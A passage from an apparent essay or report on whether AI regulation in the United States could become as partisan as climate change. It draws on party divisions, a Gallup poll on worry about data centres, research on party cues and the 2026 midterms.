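Both parties are divided on AI. Trump opposes a slowdown, while Bannon, Hawley and many Republican state politicians want limits, and Democrats haven't agreed on a policy. These divisions may not keep AI from becoming as partisan as climate change, since Skaggs remembered plenty of environmental Republicans too. Disagreeing with the party later became politically riskier. In 2010, after Inglis had accepted climate science and proposed a carbon tax, a Tea Party conservative soundly defeated him in the Republican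 primary. On AI, voters may currently be pushing Republican candidates to allow regulation instead, since Toscano and Stone found that Republican voters in the most Republican states punished candidates who supported a federal ban on state AI laws.

AI could also become partisan if it becomes linked to an older dispute, one of the four triggers described earlier. UPI (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about global warming. Most Democrats had this level of worry about data centres, but at most 38% of Republicans did. Campaigning against data centres on environmental grounds may therefore divide people along the same party lines as climate change. Complaints about electricity bills or noise would be less closely tied to the climate dispute.

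No Democrat has yet become as closely identified with AI risk as Gore was with climate change. But the research on party cues suggests that a cause can become partisan without such a figure, because many less famous Democrats can together have the same effect. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, so they will probably appear in more of the news about AI. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, Republicans' reactions will depend partly on how often that news also quotes Republicans who want limits on AI.
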